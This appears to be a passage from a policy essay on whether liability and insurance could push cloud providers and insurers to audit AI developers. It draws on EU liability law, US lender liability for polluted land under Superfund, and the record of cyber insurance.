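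The Directive allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, injured patients might have a claim if the model was defective, but the hospital could not claim for its repair costs or lost income.

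This limit can remove the incentive to enforce. In the earlier example of a $1 billion disaster, suppose $300 million of the harm falls into these categories and the developer's $100 million covers part of it. An importer is then liable for the remaining $200 million. Halving a 2% annual risk saves it an expected $2 million a year but costs $4 million, so it doesn't enforce. Enforcement would be worth the cost only if at least $500 million of the harm were recoverable.

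### What the other EU rules require of hosts

The Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability if they don't know of the illegal activity. This exemption covers cloud storage, but how far it would protect a provider that also runs a customer's model is uncertain. It does not protect a catalogue operator that acts as an importer, because under the recitals of the Product Liability Directive, an online platform in that role has the same liability as any other importer.

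The Act also bars authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for illegal activity. A host does not lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. But what it finds can still count as knowledge, so the law only partly removes the incentive not to look. EU legislators could create a specific duty to check the largest AI customers.

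The AI Act places its main duties on the company that provides the model, which must document a general-purpose model and, if the model poses systemic risks, evaluate it, reduce those risks and keep it secure. The security duty extends to the physical infrastructure, so developers have a reason to demand good security from their cloud providers. Suppliers of services or components for high-risk AI systems must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. A cloud provider might count as such a supplier, but it would be helping the developer comply rather than checking whether it does. Distributors of high-risk systems must check for the required markings and documents, but companies that offer catalogues of general-purpose models have no equivalent duty.

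The AI Act can still matter to a catalogue operator because a court may presume that a model was defective if its developer breached the Act. Hacker and Holweg treat the Act as product safety law and expect victims to rely on breaches of it when they sue under national law. An importer therefore has a reason to check that the developer has met its obligations under the Act, which is cheaper than testing the model but less informative.

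None of these laws obliges a company that only supplies computing power to check whether a customer's model is safe. It could still face a negligence claim under national law, especially after a warning. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act once it learned its autocomplete suggestions were defaming someone. They think courts will apply the same principle to companies that develop, adapt or offer AI models. A claim against a host with no control over the output would be harder to win.

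The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such negligence claims easier to prove, mainly through access to evidence and a presumption of causation. It would not have created a duty to inspect customers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and Hacker and Holweg believe this left a significant gap, particularly in enforcement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants them to cover the testing and development of AI. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act is enough.

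### Which hosts gain a reason to audit

Cloud providers have the strongest incentive to audit when they sell a model under their own brand or substantially modify it. They are then liable for the model's defects, and they can't easily avoid that liability by dropping the brand or the modification, because it is part of what they sell.

An importer has the same incentive but can avoid liability more easily. It can ask the American developer to set up a European subsidiary that places the model on the market, which makes the cloud provider a distributor. The subsidiary may have almost no money. The Bundestag saw a similar problem with the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, and asked the German government to consider compulsory insurance for them and a privately funded compensation scheme. The Directive allows member states to set up schemes for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't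 require them to. Without such a scheme, every company liable to a victim could be bankrupt, while the cloud provider that sold the model would only have to give her the name and address of one of them.

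## Banks made liable for polluted land

No court has yet made a cloud provider pay for an accident that its customer could not afford, so the best evidence on how a liable supplier behaves comes from bank lending. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a US bank that lent to a polluter could have to pay to clean up the polluter's land. Courts disagreed about when a bank was liable, and Congress narrowed that liability in 1996. Economists have since used these differences in liability to measure whether liable lenders made their borrowers pollute less.

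### How lenders became exposed

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), better known as Superfund, in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old landfill at Love Canal in New York. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a contaminated site and charge the responsible parties, including its current owner and operator. Liability is strict, and any one party can owe the whole bill. The EPA put the average cost of a cleanup at $25 million, according to Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability*.

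A mortgage gives a bank a legal interest in its borrower's land, so Congress exempted lenders that held such an interest to secure a loan "without participating in the management" of the site. It did not define participating or say whether the exemption survived foreclosure, when a bank takes over the property of a borrower that has stopped paying. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago contrasted two early rulings. One court excused a bank that had held a foreclosed site for four months. Another made Maryland Bank & Trust, which had kept its site for four years, pay more than $500,000 in cleanup and court costs.

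*United States v. Fleet Factors* was the case that alarmed lenders. Fleet had financed a factory in Georgia. When the factory defaulted, Fleet foreclosed on its inventory and equipment and arranged for their removal. American Banker's *Ruling Guides Lenders in Preserving Exemption from Cleanup Liability* recounts that the EPA found asbestos debris and several hundred drums of hazardous chemicals there in 1984. Fleet refused to clean up the site, so the EPA did the work and sued for the cost.

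In May 1990 the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia wrote that a lender could be liable if it took part in the borrower's financial management "to a degree indicating a capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste. The lender did not need to have run the borrower's factory day to day. The judges reasoned that this would encourage lenders to investigate borrowers' environmental practices and build the risk into loan terms. The same theory underlies proposals to hold cloud providers liable.

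The court had decided only that the case should go to trial, and some lawyers thought banks were overreacting. In *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability*, Fogarty (1991), an EPA lawyer giving his personal view, read the decision as requiring a lender to have some real involvement in the borrower's affairs before its capacity to influence the borrower counted toward liability. Later in 1990, the appeals court for the western states held in *Bergsoe Metal* that a lender had to have actually managed the site to be liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear Fleet's appeal, which left the two courts' different standards in place, so a lender's risk depended partly on where its borrower's factory was.

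In April 1992 the EPA tried to settle the matter with a rule that largely followed *Bergsoe* and also protected banks that foreclosed and then tried to sell the property. An appeals court struck down the rule in February 1994 because Congress had not given the EPA the power to define who was liable. The EPA kept following the rule in its own enforcement, but private parties could still sue lenders for cleanup costs.

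Congress ended the uncertainty in September 1996 with a few provisions in a spending law several thousand pages long. Buzbee (1996), in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*, noted that Congress held no public hearings on the final wording. Under the statute, a lender is liable as an owner or operator only if it actually takes part in management, and the capacity to influence management is not enough. A lender can also foreclose without becoming liable if it resells the property as soon as is commercially reasonable.

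### Why supervising a borrower was risky

A bank that wants a borrower to handle chemicals properly might inspect the factory, demand changes and, if the loan goes bad, put one of its own people on the board. Before 1996, a claimant could present these steps as participation in management. The Federal Reserve's *Environmental Liability* (1991) told banks to investigate borrowers in high-risk industries more closely. It also warned that their efforts to control environmental risk must not look like an active role in running the borrower's business, such as helping with operating decisions or choosing managers.

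Buzbee thought that *Fleet Factors* might have led lenders to stop supervising borrowers or to refuse risky collateral. This is plausible, but the two courts' tests created different incentives. Under *Bergsoe*, a bank was safe if it did not use its power over the borrower. Under the broad reading of *Fleet Factors*, a bank whose loan terms gave it that power was exposed even if it never used it, so using it added less risk than under *Bergsoe*. The bank could avoid liability by giving up the power, but protecting its loan would then have been harder.

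The 1996 statute lists things a lender may do without being treated as taking part in management. A lender may write environmental promises into the loan, inspect the site, enforce the loan's terms and advise the borrower on avoiding default. It becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would.

This made it safe for a bank to inspect the land, but it also removed most of the legal penalty for not inspecting. In the earlier cloud example, a statute like the 1996 one would bring the provider's chance of liability close to zero with or without an audit, so the provider would not audit or enforce. If only an audit brought full protection, the provider would enforce once its chance of liability without one exceeded about 22%. Legislators who wanted cloud providers to audit could borrow the 1996 list of protected activities, but they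 would need to keep some liability for providers that did none of them.

### What the banks did

The Federal Reserve described three levels of checks, depending on the risk. A loan officer could begin with questionnaires, interviews and a look at the site's past uses. If that raised concerns, a qualified person would study the borrower's records and visit the site. At the highest level, an environmental engineer would test the air, soil or groundwater. Banks also required borrowers to obey environmental law and to indemnify them for cleanup costs, though the Federal Reserve warned that such promises were "only as secure as the borrower's financial strength".

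Checks like these became routine. *Comparison of New Zealand and US Institutional Lenders and Investors Attitudes* (Bond, Kinnard and colleagues, 1998) summarised earlier US surveys, in which well over 90% of lenders required an initial site assessment for every commercial or industrial loan. About 40% avoided lending on contaminated property whenever they could. Those that did lend usually charged higher interest, required faster repayment and lent less relative to the property's value.

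It is harder to tell how many businesses lost their loans. In 1991 the American Bankers Association reported preliminary results from its survey of lenders, in which 63% of 7,041 had rejected applications for fear of hazardous-waste liability. More than 275 had abandoned collateral rather than foreclose. The association was lobbying for relief at the time, and the 63% could presumably include banks that had rejected one application and approved many similar ones. *Lenders' perspectives on environmental issues* (1992) reported a survey from late 1990 in which contamination did not seem to reduce banks' interest in lending but did make them investigate more strictly.

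The SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) is a better source because its researchers questioned borrowers. They surveyed 1,322 small firms and modelled how each firm's environmental risk affected its loan applications. More than one in ten applicants said environmental liability had made it harder to get capital. Just over a fifth of these firms said lenders had rejected them on environmental grounds, which suggests that roughly 2% of all applicants were rejected for this reason. Almost two-thirds of the rejected firms got no capital from any lender they approached.

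Riskier firms were more likely to be refused by at least one lender, but in the sample as a whole they were not significantly less likely to raise the full amount or finish their project. Manufacturers were less likely to do either. Among firms that had not applied, the riskier ones were more likely to say that environmental liability had influenced their decision not to apply, so a count of rejected applications misses some of the effect.

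Firms that wanted to borrow to comply with environmental rules, for example by buying pollution-control equipment, had more trouble than other borrowers persuading banks to lend despite their environmental risk. This over-enforcement is counterproductive because banks that fear pollution refuse loans that would reduce it. A cloud provider could similarly refuse computing power to a developer that needs it to test or repair a dangerous model.

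The banks' caution seems large compared with what they had paid for cleanups. *Dodging Toxic Liability* (Donahue 1991), a critical account of the lobbying, reported that the EPA had identified 34 Superfund cases involving lenders. Only six of the country's more than 30,000 lenders had contributed to a cleanup. Even if each of the six had paid the full cost of an average cleanup, the total spread across all lenders would have been at most $5,000 each over the law's first decade. None of the 20 largest bank holding companies had reported environmental liabilities in its latest annual filing.

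But a small bank could lose $25 million on a modest loan, so the average would not have reassured it much. Banks also had a reason to check for contamination apart from lawsuits. The Federal Reserve said that banks more often lost money by abandoning contaminated collateral because cleaning it up would cost more than the borrower owed. It also instructed its examiners to review banks' environmental policies, so banks probably adopted some of the new procedures because of pressure from regulators.

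### Whether borrowers polluted less

The surveys show that banks asked more questions, but not that factories became cleaner. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, used the 1996 statute to test whether they did. He compared factories in the three *Fleet Factors* states, where lenders' exposure to liability fell most, with factories elsewhere, before and after the change. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally. He matched EPA records on each plant's chemicals with confidential Census records on its output and staff.

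After 1996, pollution released on site rose by 13.7% in the three states relative to the rest, and plants there were 17.54% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation. They also made fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output did not change measurably, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution. Employment rose by about 2%, so the earlier liability may have held it down.

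The increase in pollution was larger among firms that were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy, and for the most toxic chemicals. In these cases, a liable lender stands to lose the most and the borrower has the most trouble finding money elsewhere. Smokestack emissions, which Superfund does not regulate, did not change. This supports Bellon's explanation, but it also suggests that liable lenders press borrowers only about harm they might have to pay for. A cloud provider liable only for cyberattacks would have no legal reason to ask about other kinds of harm.

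Bellon did not have good data on each firm's bank loans in 2021, so he inferred the banks' influence from the pattern of pollution. The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* adds evidence on loan terms. Lenders with more liability offered less favourable prices and may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers more closely. The 2026 version also reports that investment in pollution-reducing technology fell by 14.7% when liability fell. The 2021 draft reported a 36.64% fall in process-related pollution reduction, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result also rests on one change in the law and three neighbouring states. Bellon found no divergence in pollution before the change and no sign that the states' economies had diverged, but he can't rule out every other local cause.

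The result goes against Pitchford's prediction that lender liability can increase accidents, and agrees with the 2022 study of creditors and corporate pollution.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied parent companies instead of lenders. Before *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), some courts had made a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup if it could control the subsidiary. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the ruling reduced parents' exposure with plants in regions that already followed a narrow rule. Their sample included 6,953 parent companies, which had an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each.

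Over the next five years, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants, and production changes that reduce pollution fell by 15–17%. Output and employment did not change measurably. The less solvent subsidiaries accounted for most of the increase, as Shavell's account of judgment-proof companies predicts. But a parent company can give its subsidiary orders, whereas a bank or a cloud provider has to bargain, so Bellon's study is more relevant to cloud computing.

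Neither study supports the view that liability for someone else's pollution makes no difference. They also don't establish whether the cleaner land was worth the loans that businesses lost. Some research on deterrence in general is more sceptical. Akey and Appel cite a 2017 paper by Shapira and Zingales, who argued that companies can understand their legal liability for pollution and still pollute.

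### What made land easier to audit than AI

A bank could act on its liability because it could find out, for a modest price, whether a site was contaminated. US lenders now usually begin with a Phase I assessment, in which a consultant reviews records, interviews people and inspects the site. If that gives grounds for suspicion, a Phase II assessment takes samples. According to RMA's *New CDR Data Could Help Banks Better Assess Enviro Risk* (2024), a survey of bankers put the average Phase II at $12,785, and banks often pass the cost to the borrower. Against a $25 million cleanup, a test at that price is worth buying if it has even a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the loss. (Since the cleanup figure is from the early 1990s, inflation would make the test look even cheaper.)

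Lenders were having land checked for contamination before there was an official standard for doing so. Superfund protected a buyer who had investigated properly and had no reason to know of the contamination, but the Federal Reserve complained in 1991 that the law gave little guidance on how much investigation was enough. American Banker's *Lenders Seeking Ways to Ease Pain of Cleanup Liability* reports that the American Society for Testing Materials, a private standards body, had taken up the problem and was considering a questionnaire for most borrowers, with a records search and some testing for businesses normally associated with pollution. Buzbee credited investigations done for lenders with raising the standard that buyers had to meet.

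In 2005 the EPA issued a rule on what counts as a proper inquiry. GlobeSt's *OCC's Advice for Lending on Contaminated Properties* (2014) explains that a buyer can satisfy the rule by having an "environmental professional", a term the rule defines, follow the private standard. The assessor's report therefore has legal as well as practical value. It can still be poor, and RMA warns banks to beware of low-cost Phase I assessments.

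Under the original defence, a buyer who discovered contamination and bought the land anyway lost protection. Congress changed this rule, and the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, notes that since 2002 a buyer who meets certain conditions can know about contamination and still avoid liability for it. A defence based on AI audits would need a similar rule, because an honest auditor will rarely report that a frontier model carries no risk.

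AI safety has some of these pieces. Developers and outside evaluators such as METR test models for dangerous abilities, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models. But there is no accepted test of whether a frontier model is safe enough to host, and evaluators don't yet have agreed professional qualifications. The banks didn't have a standard at first either, and demand from liable lenders helped to produce one, which is a fair argument for not waiting until AI audits are perfect. However, consultants in 1990 could already have a laboratory check soil for known chemicals, while AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure.

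The hazard is also harder to assess. A drum of solvent buried under a factory before the loan stays there until someone digs it up, but a developer can retrain a model the day after an audit, and a user may find a dangerous ability that the auditor missed. For pollution that continued after the loan, banks could consult EPA records on the plant. A cloud provider that rents out only hardware has no such outside record of what its customer's model does.

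Lenders still order site assessments three decades after Congress reduced their liability, mainly because contaminated land makes poor collateral. Apart from liability, cloud providers have much less financial reason to check the developers they host, unless they own shares in them, because the providers' chips are worth just as much after a customer's model has caused a disaster.

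## Whether cyber insurers improved their customers' security

Banks checked their borrowers' land because their own money was at risk. If a cloud provider buys insurance against claims over its customers' models, the insurer takes on most of the potential loss and has most of the reason to check those customers. Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers do this. It covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, including the cost of lawsuits, repairs and sometimes ransoms.

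In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), officials and companies then believed that insurers would spread good security practice better than government could, because insurers had the claims data and could update their policies every year.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

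Insurance starts at a disadvantage in improving security because insured companies gain less from preventing losses, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a company faces a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million breach and could halve that chance for $60,000 a year. Without insurance, it would spend the money because the precaution saves it an expected $100,000 a year. With a policy that covers everything above the first $1 million, the precaution saves the company only $10,000 a year, so it wouldn't spend the $60,000.

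The insurer now has the most to gain from the precaution, an expected $90,000 a year. If it can verify that the company has taken it, it can cut the premium by $70,000 and both come out ahead. (The figures are invented.)

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often have better information than government agencies and stronger reasons to use it. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss the customer avoids, and an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can attract customers by charging less.

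Their condensed version for the Cato Institute describes how insurers do this. Before selling a policy, an insurer asks about the applicant's precautions and may inspect the site. It then charges careful customers less. Car insurers, for example, often took 20% off the premium for drivers who fitted an anti-theft tracking device. An insurer can also make cover conditional on a precaution, or give advice, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to look at landfills. Some insurers also pay for research, such as crash tests, and lobby for stricter law.

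After a loss, the insurer investigates and can refuse to pay if the customer lied on the application. Checking at this stage is cheaper than verifying every application beforehand, because only customers who file claims need a thorough check.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also study insurance law, objected in 2022 that most of this only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. In the example, the discount restored a precaution that the company would have taken without insurance. To make the world safer, the insurer has to get the company to take more care than it would have taken uninsured. That could happen if the insurer knows of a precaution that the company has overlooked, or if the company took too little care to begin with because it couldn't pay the damages it might owe.

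Abraham and Schwarcz also doubted that competing insurers would invest much in prevention. Trout (2025) explains their reasoning in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*: if one insurer pays to make its customers safer, a rival can offer those customers a lower premium and take the benefit. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, accepts this problem but thinks insurers can still reduce harm on balance in some markets.

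### Cheap cover and few questions

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) divides the history of cyber insurance into phases of experimentation, data breaches and ransomware. The data breach phase owed a lot to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of a theft could sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits.

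For most of the following years, insurers competed hard for new customers, which the industry calls a soft market. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore looked at what insurers were asking of customers by 2019. They interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) at Lloyd's of London and compared their answers with earlier studies. The sample was small, but the larger studies mostly had similar findings.

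One of those studies covered 235 filings that insurers made with US regulators. In 45% of the pricing formulas, the customer's security made no difference to the price. The application forms collected only basic information about the customer's technology. Larger customers often skipped the forms and answered questions in a meeting or on a phone call, and some questions went unanswered.

The Lloyd's underwriters gave discounts for good security overall, but they couldn't say what any single precaution was worth. One said that keeping good logs would earn a customer a discount of less than 10%. In the example above, a fair premium without the precaution would be $180,000, so a 10% discount would save the company $18,000. Even with the $10,000 it saves on its own share of the losses, the company would recover less than half the cost of the precaution. Woods and Moore compared such discounts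 to cinemas offering cheap student tickets to encourage people to go to university.

Policies rarely required customers to maintain their security after buying cover. In the first known case of its kind, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left systems on factory settings and used software too old to patch, contrary to what it had written on its application. People in the industry mostly concluded that Cottage should have negotiated the security requirements out of its contract.

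Competition explains much of this leniency. Customers usually buy through brokers, who steered applicants to the insurers that asked the least. Brokers typically earn a percentage of the premium, so they earn more by arranging broad cover with few conditions than a cheaper policy with strict ones. An insurer that asked harder questions would probably have lost business without making anyone safer.

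Insurers could have avoided this problem by agreeing on minimum requirements, but Woods and Moore thought such an agreement would probably break competition law. Payment card companies do have a joint security standard for shops, and can stop a shop that ignores it from taking cards. Even so, after almost every well-known card theft, investigators found that the victim had not complied with the standard.

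MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) similarly concluded that insurance had so far fallen short of expectations as a way to improve security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, which they wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, also questioned whether insurers could ever collect reliable enough data.

### What changed after the ransomware losses

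Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) reports that ransomware attacks rose by 300% in 2020 and that the sums attackers demanded rose by more than 170% in a year. Insurers had not expected the claims. They raised premiums steeply, limited how much they would cover and began turning away applicants who lacked basic protections.

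Insurers' best-known demand was for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. In late April 2021, attackers entered the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, using the password to an unused account that lacked this protection. They demanded a ransom on 7 May. Colonial, which had a $15 million cyber policy, paid $4.4 million.

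By this time brokers couldn't easily find another insurer that asked fewer questions. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods argues that buyers had long sought the lowest standards and prices, and that ransomware "shattered this equilibrium", giving insurers who understood security a chance to apply that knowledge. Woods works for Coalition, a cyber insurer, according to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*. But he had co-written the sceptical study of 2019, so it would be unfair to attribute his change of view to his employer alone.

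Schwarcz and Wolff are much less impressed. They say that most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry, and that a questionnaire can't establish whether a precaution works. A company that truthfully says it uses multi-factor authentication may have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts, which is nearly what happened at Colonial.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An insurer can refuse everyone who lacks multi-factor authentication and then set premiums for the remaining customers based on their revenue. This would push the companies with the weakest security to meet a minimum standard, but give the others no reason to exceed it.

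Trout reports that premiums and loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) have since returned to roughly their pre-pandemic levels, and cites a 2025 report in which the broker Aon calls the market "buyer-friendly". If competition made insurers lenient in the 2010s, it could do so again. An adviser at CyberCube told Cybersecurity Dive that companies with weak security may still face more scrutiny and narrower cover. That may be right, but CyberCube sells risk models to insurers and so has an interest in saying it.

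### What recent figures can and can't establish

Most of the recent evidence that insurers improve their customers' security comes from insurers. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, says insurers influence their customers' security and pay customers' claims. Its main figure, from the broker Willis Towers Watson, is that 92% of the potential losses customers reported were covered by their policies. That figure is about whether policies pay, so it doesn't show whether companies became harder to hack.

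Cowbell, a cyber insurer, reported in 2026 that ransom payments had dropped by 44% even though claims had surged. It also said that more than 95% of customers who used its free penetration tests, in which a specialist tries to break into a company's systems, had not yet made a claim (Risk & Insurance's *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports*). Without the same figure for customers who didn't take the test, this is weak evidence that the tests prevented claims. Most policyholders don't claim in a given year, and companies that volunteer for a test are probably more careful than average.

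In a car insurance study that Trout describes, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than others, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring began. None of the cyber studies here separates how secure customers already were from how much their insurer improved their security.

British insurers paid out nearly £200 million for cyber incidents in 2024, 230% more than the year before, and malware and ransomware rose from 32% to 51% of claims. Security Management's *Malware and Ransomware Are to Blame for Rising Number of Cyber Insurance Claims* reports these figures from the insurers' own trade association. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse, because payouts could have grown if more companies bought cover or a few very large attacks succeeded. But the figures do suggest that stricter requirements had not brought ransomware under control.

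So there is decent evidence that insurers demanded more after 2020, and fairly little on how much harm this prevented.

### Why insurers know so little

Fire insurers can study decades of fires, but cyber insurers have far fewer useful records because companies hide incidents when they can and attackers change their methods in response to new defences. Last year's losses may therefore be a poor guide to next year's. Woods and Moore add that the insurers with the most claims data tended to keep it to themselves because they saw it as a competitive advantage.

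Trout defends the industry's ability to set prices. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, which moved office staff onto hastily arranged home connections, and notes that cyber insurance has otherwise been consistently profitable. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in claims to 2019 and 2020, so it seems to have started before the pandemic. Trout also concedes that profits across the whole market are weak evidence that an insurer can tell one customer's risk from another's. An insurer can stay in business by pricing the average risk correctly, but it can't reward good security without knowing which customers are more secure.

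The law makes the shortage of data worse. After a breach, the insurer often appoints a lawyer to run the response, and the lawyer hires the investigators. In the US this can make their findings legally privileged, so that people suing the company can't obtain them. The lawyer may also prefer that the investigators write down very little. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff that found insurers reduce their customers' liability, but increase the risk of harm, by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. Insurers may also avoid collecting detailed accounts of incidents, in case claimants obtain them.

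Insurers have a financial motive to hide what breach investigations find. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, which Schwarcz and Wolff quote, put the average company's legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, slightly more than the $990,000 it spent on detecting and investigating the attack. An insurer that pays for lawsuits can save money by making breaches rarer or by making them harder to sue over, and the second is often cheaper. Hiding the findings also prevents other companies, and even the insurer, from learning which defences failed.

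A cloud provider's insurer would face a similar choice. If the provider's liability depended on what it knew about a hosted developer, the insurer's cheapest way to reduce claims might be to advise the provider to stop asking the developer questions. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better alongside strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security roundtable, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

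### When paying the ransom is cheapest

Suppose rebuilding a customer's systems would cost the insurer $5 million and the attackers demand a $2 million ransom. If the attackers are likely to keep their word, paying saves the insurer $3 million and gets the customer back to work sooner. But the payment also finances attacks on other companies. Many of them are insured elsewhere or uninsured, so the insurer has little reason to count their losses.

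Insurance may even attract attackers, since a company with cover is more likely to be able to pay. Economists call this third-party moral hazard, because the policy changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. RUSI's *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, based on a year of interviews and workshops, found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay than uninsured ones.

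Ransom payments can encourage kidnapping as well as cyberattacks, but kidnap insurers seem to have contained this problem better than cyber insurers. Trout cites research finding that the few insurers that dominate the kidnap market go to some lengths to avoid making kidnapping more attractive. Because there are so few, an insurer that overpays is likely to face higher demands itself later. Cyber insurance has many more sellers, so each bears less of the harm its payments cause.

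### NotPetya and the war exclusions

Insurance depends on customers not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than about $130 million. But if a flaw in widely used software leads a fifth of its customers to file claims in the same week, the insurer owes $2 billion. Selling to customers in different countries and industries does not prevent these correlated losses when those customers all run Windows or rent from the same cloud provider.

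In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and destroyed data on their computers. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion, compared with $60 million for WannaCry, another attack that year. The drug maker Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion.

Some insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. The main disputes were over property policies that did not clearly include or exclude cyberattacks. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the war exclusion did not apply to Merck's losses, and Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024.

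Trout treats NotPetya as a test that cyber insurers passed, since they paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in the year of the attack. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Merck's claim, nearly half of the NotPetya total, fell on property insurers and would hardly have affected the ratio for cyber policies.

The attacks of this period also didn't make underwriters much more demanding. Woods and Moore cite a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals in which only 15% said that large events such as WannaCry had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting, and 45% said they had no effect.

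Insurers responded mainly by rewriting their contracts. From March 2023, Lloyd's required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks severe enough to significantly impair a country's ability to function. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure. One can see why, since forecasts of a really bad year are many times larger than NotPetya. Coalition estimated in 2023 that insured US losses in a once-in-250-years event would be about $30 billion. (This is an insurer's estimate, and published figures vary a great deal.)

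An exclusion limits the insurer's losses without making the customer's computers safer. It also removes the insurer's incentive to prevent the excluded loss, so insurers have the least interest in preventing the disasters that matter most to everybody else. The effect on security is probably modest when the same precaution stops both criminals and foreign states, as installing software updates often does. It would be larger for precautions that only help in a catastrophe.

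Insurers have asked governments to cover the most extreme losses. Woods and Moore advised governments against this until there was a real shortage of cover. The market seemed to have too few buyers at the time, and a government guarantee for insurers would not fix that. Other critics ask why taxpayers should pay for companies that, like many of NotPetya's victims, failed to install an available update.

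### When insurers' demands worked

The push for multi-factor authentication is the best example of cyber insurers changing what customers did, and several things made it possible. Cover was scarce, so a customer who refused couldn't easily switch insurers. The remedy was a standard product that most companies could install, and insurers could at least ask whether they had. Ransomware claims also arrived quickly and in large numbers, so insurers soon noticed which weaknesses were costing them money. With asbestos, by contrast, the lawsuits came decades after the exposure, when it was too late to charge careless companies more.

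People in the industry also told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above roughly $100 million than to smaller ones. An insurer can easily justify a $50,000 inspection for a policy that large, but not for one that brings in $5,000 a year.

Specialised insurers seem to do better, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that such insurers can reduce losses. Trout's main example is American Nuclear Insurers, which insures US nuclear power plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those with worse results. It also has a monopoly on part of the cover that plants must buy by law, so a rival can't win its customers by asking less of them.

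A policy for a large cloud provider would easily be big enough to justify inspections, but the insurer would still have to know which checks on hosted developers prevent losses. Cyber insurers settled on multi-factor authentication only after paying claims for many similar attacks. No insurer could afford to pay for enough catastrophic AI accidents to learn which checks prevent them.

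## Insurance for AI companies

A few insurers now sell policies designed for AI accidents, and some of them test a company's models before insuring it. If AI developers had to buy such policies, insurers might do the safety checks that cloud providers have little reason to do. But the market is small, and other insurers are excluding AI risks from their existing policies.

### Insurers that exclude AI

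The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The industry calls this silent cover, and it leaves a lot of room for disputes after a loss.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most US insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. The exclusions took effect in January 2026.

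National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of the forms. CG 40 47 excludes all of these claims if they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the separate cover for a company's products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content. That definition would include almost any chatbot or coding agent.

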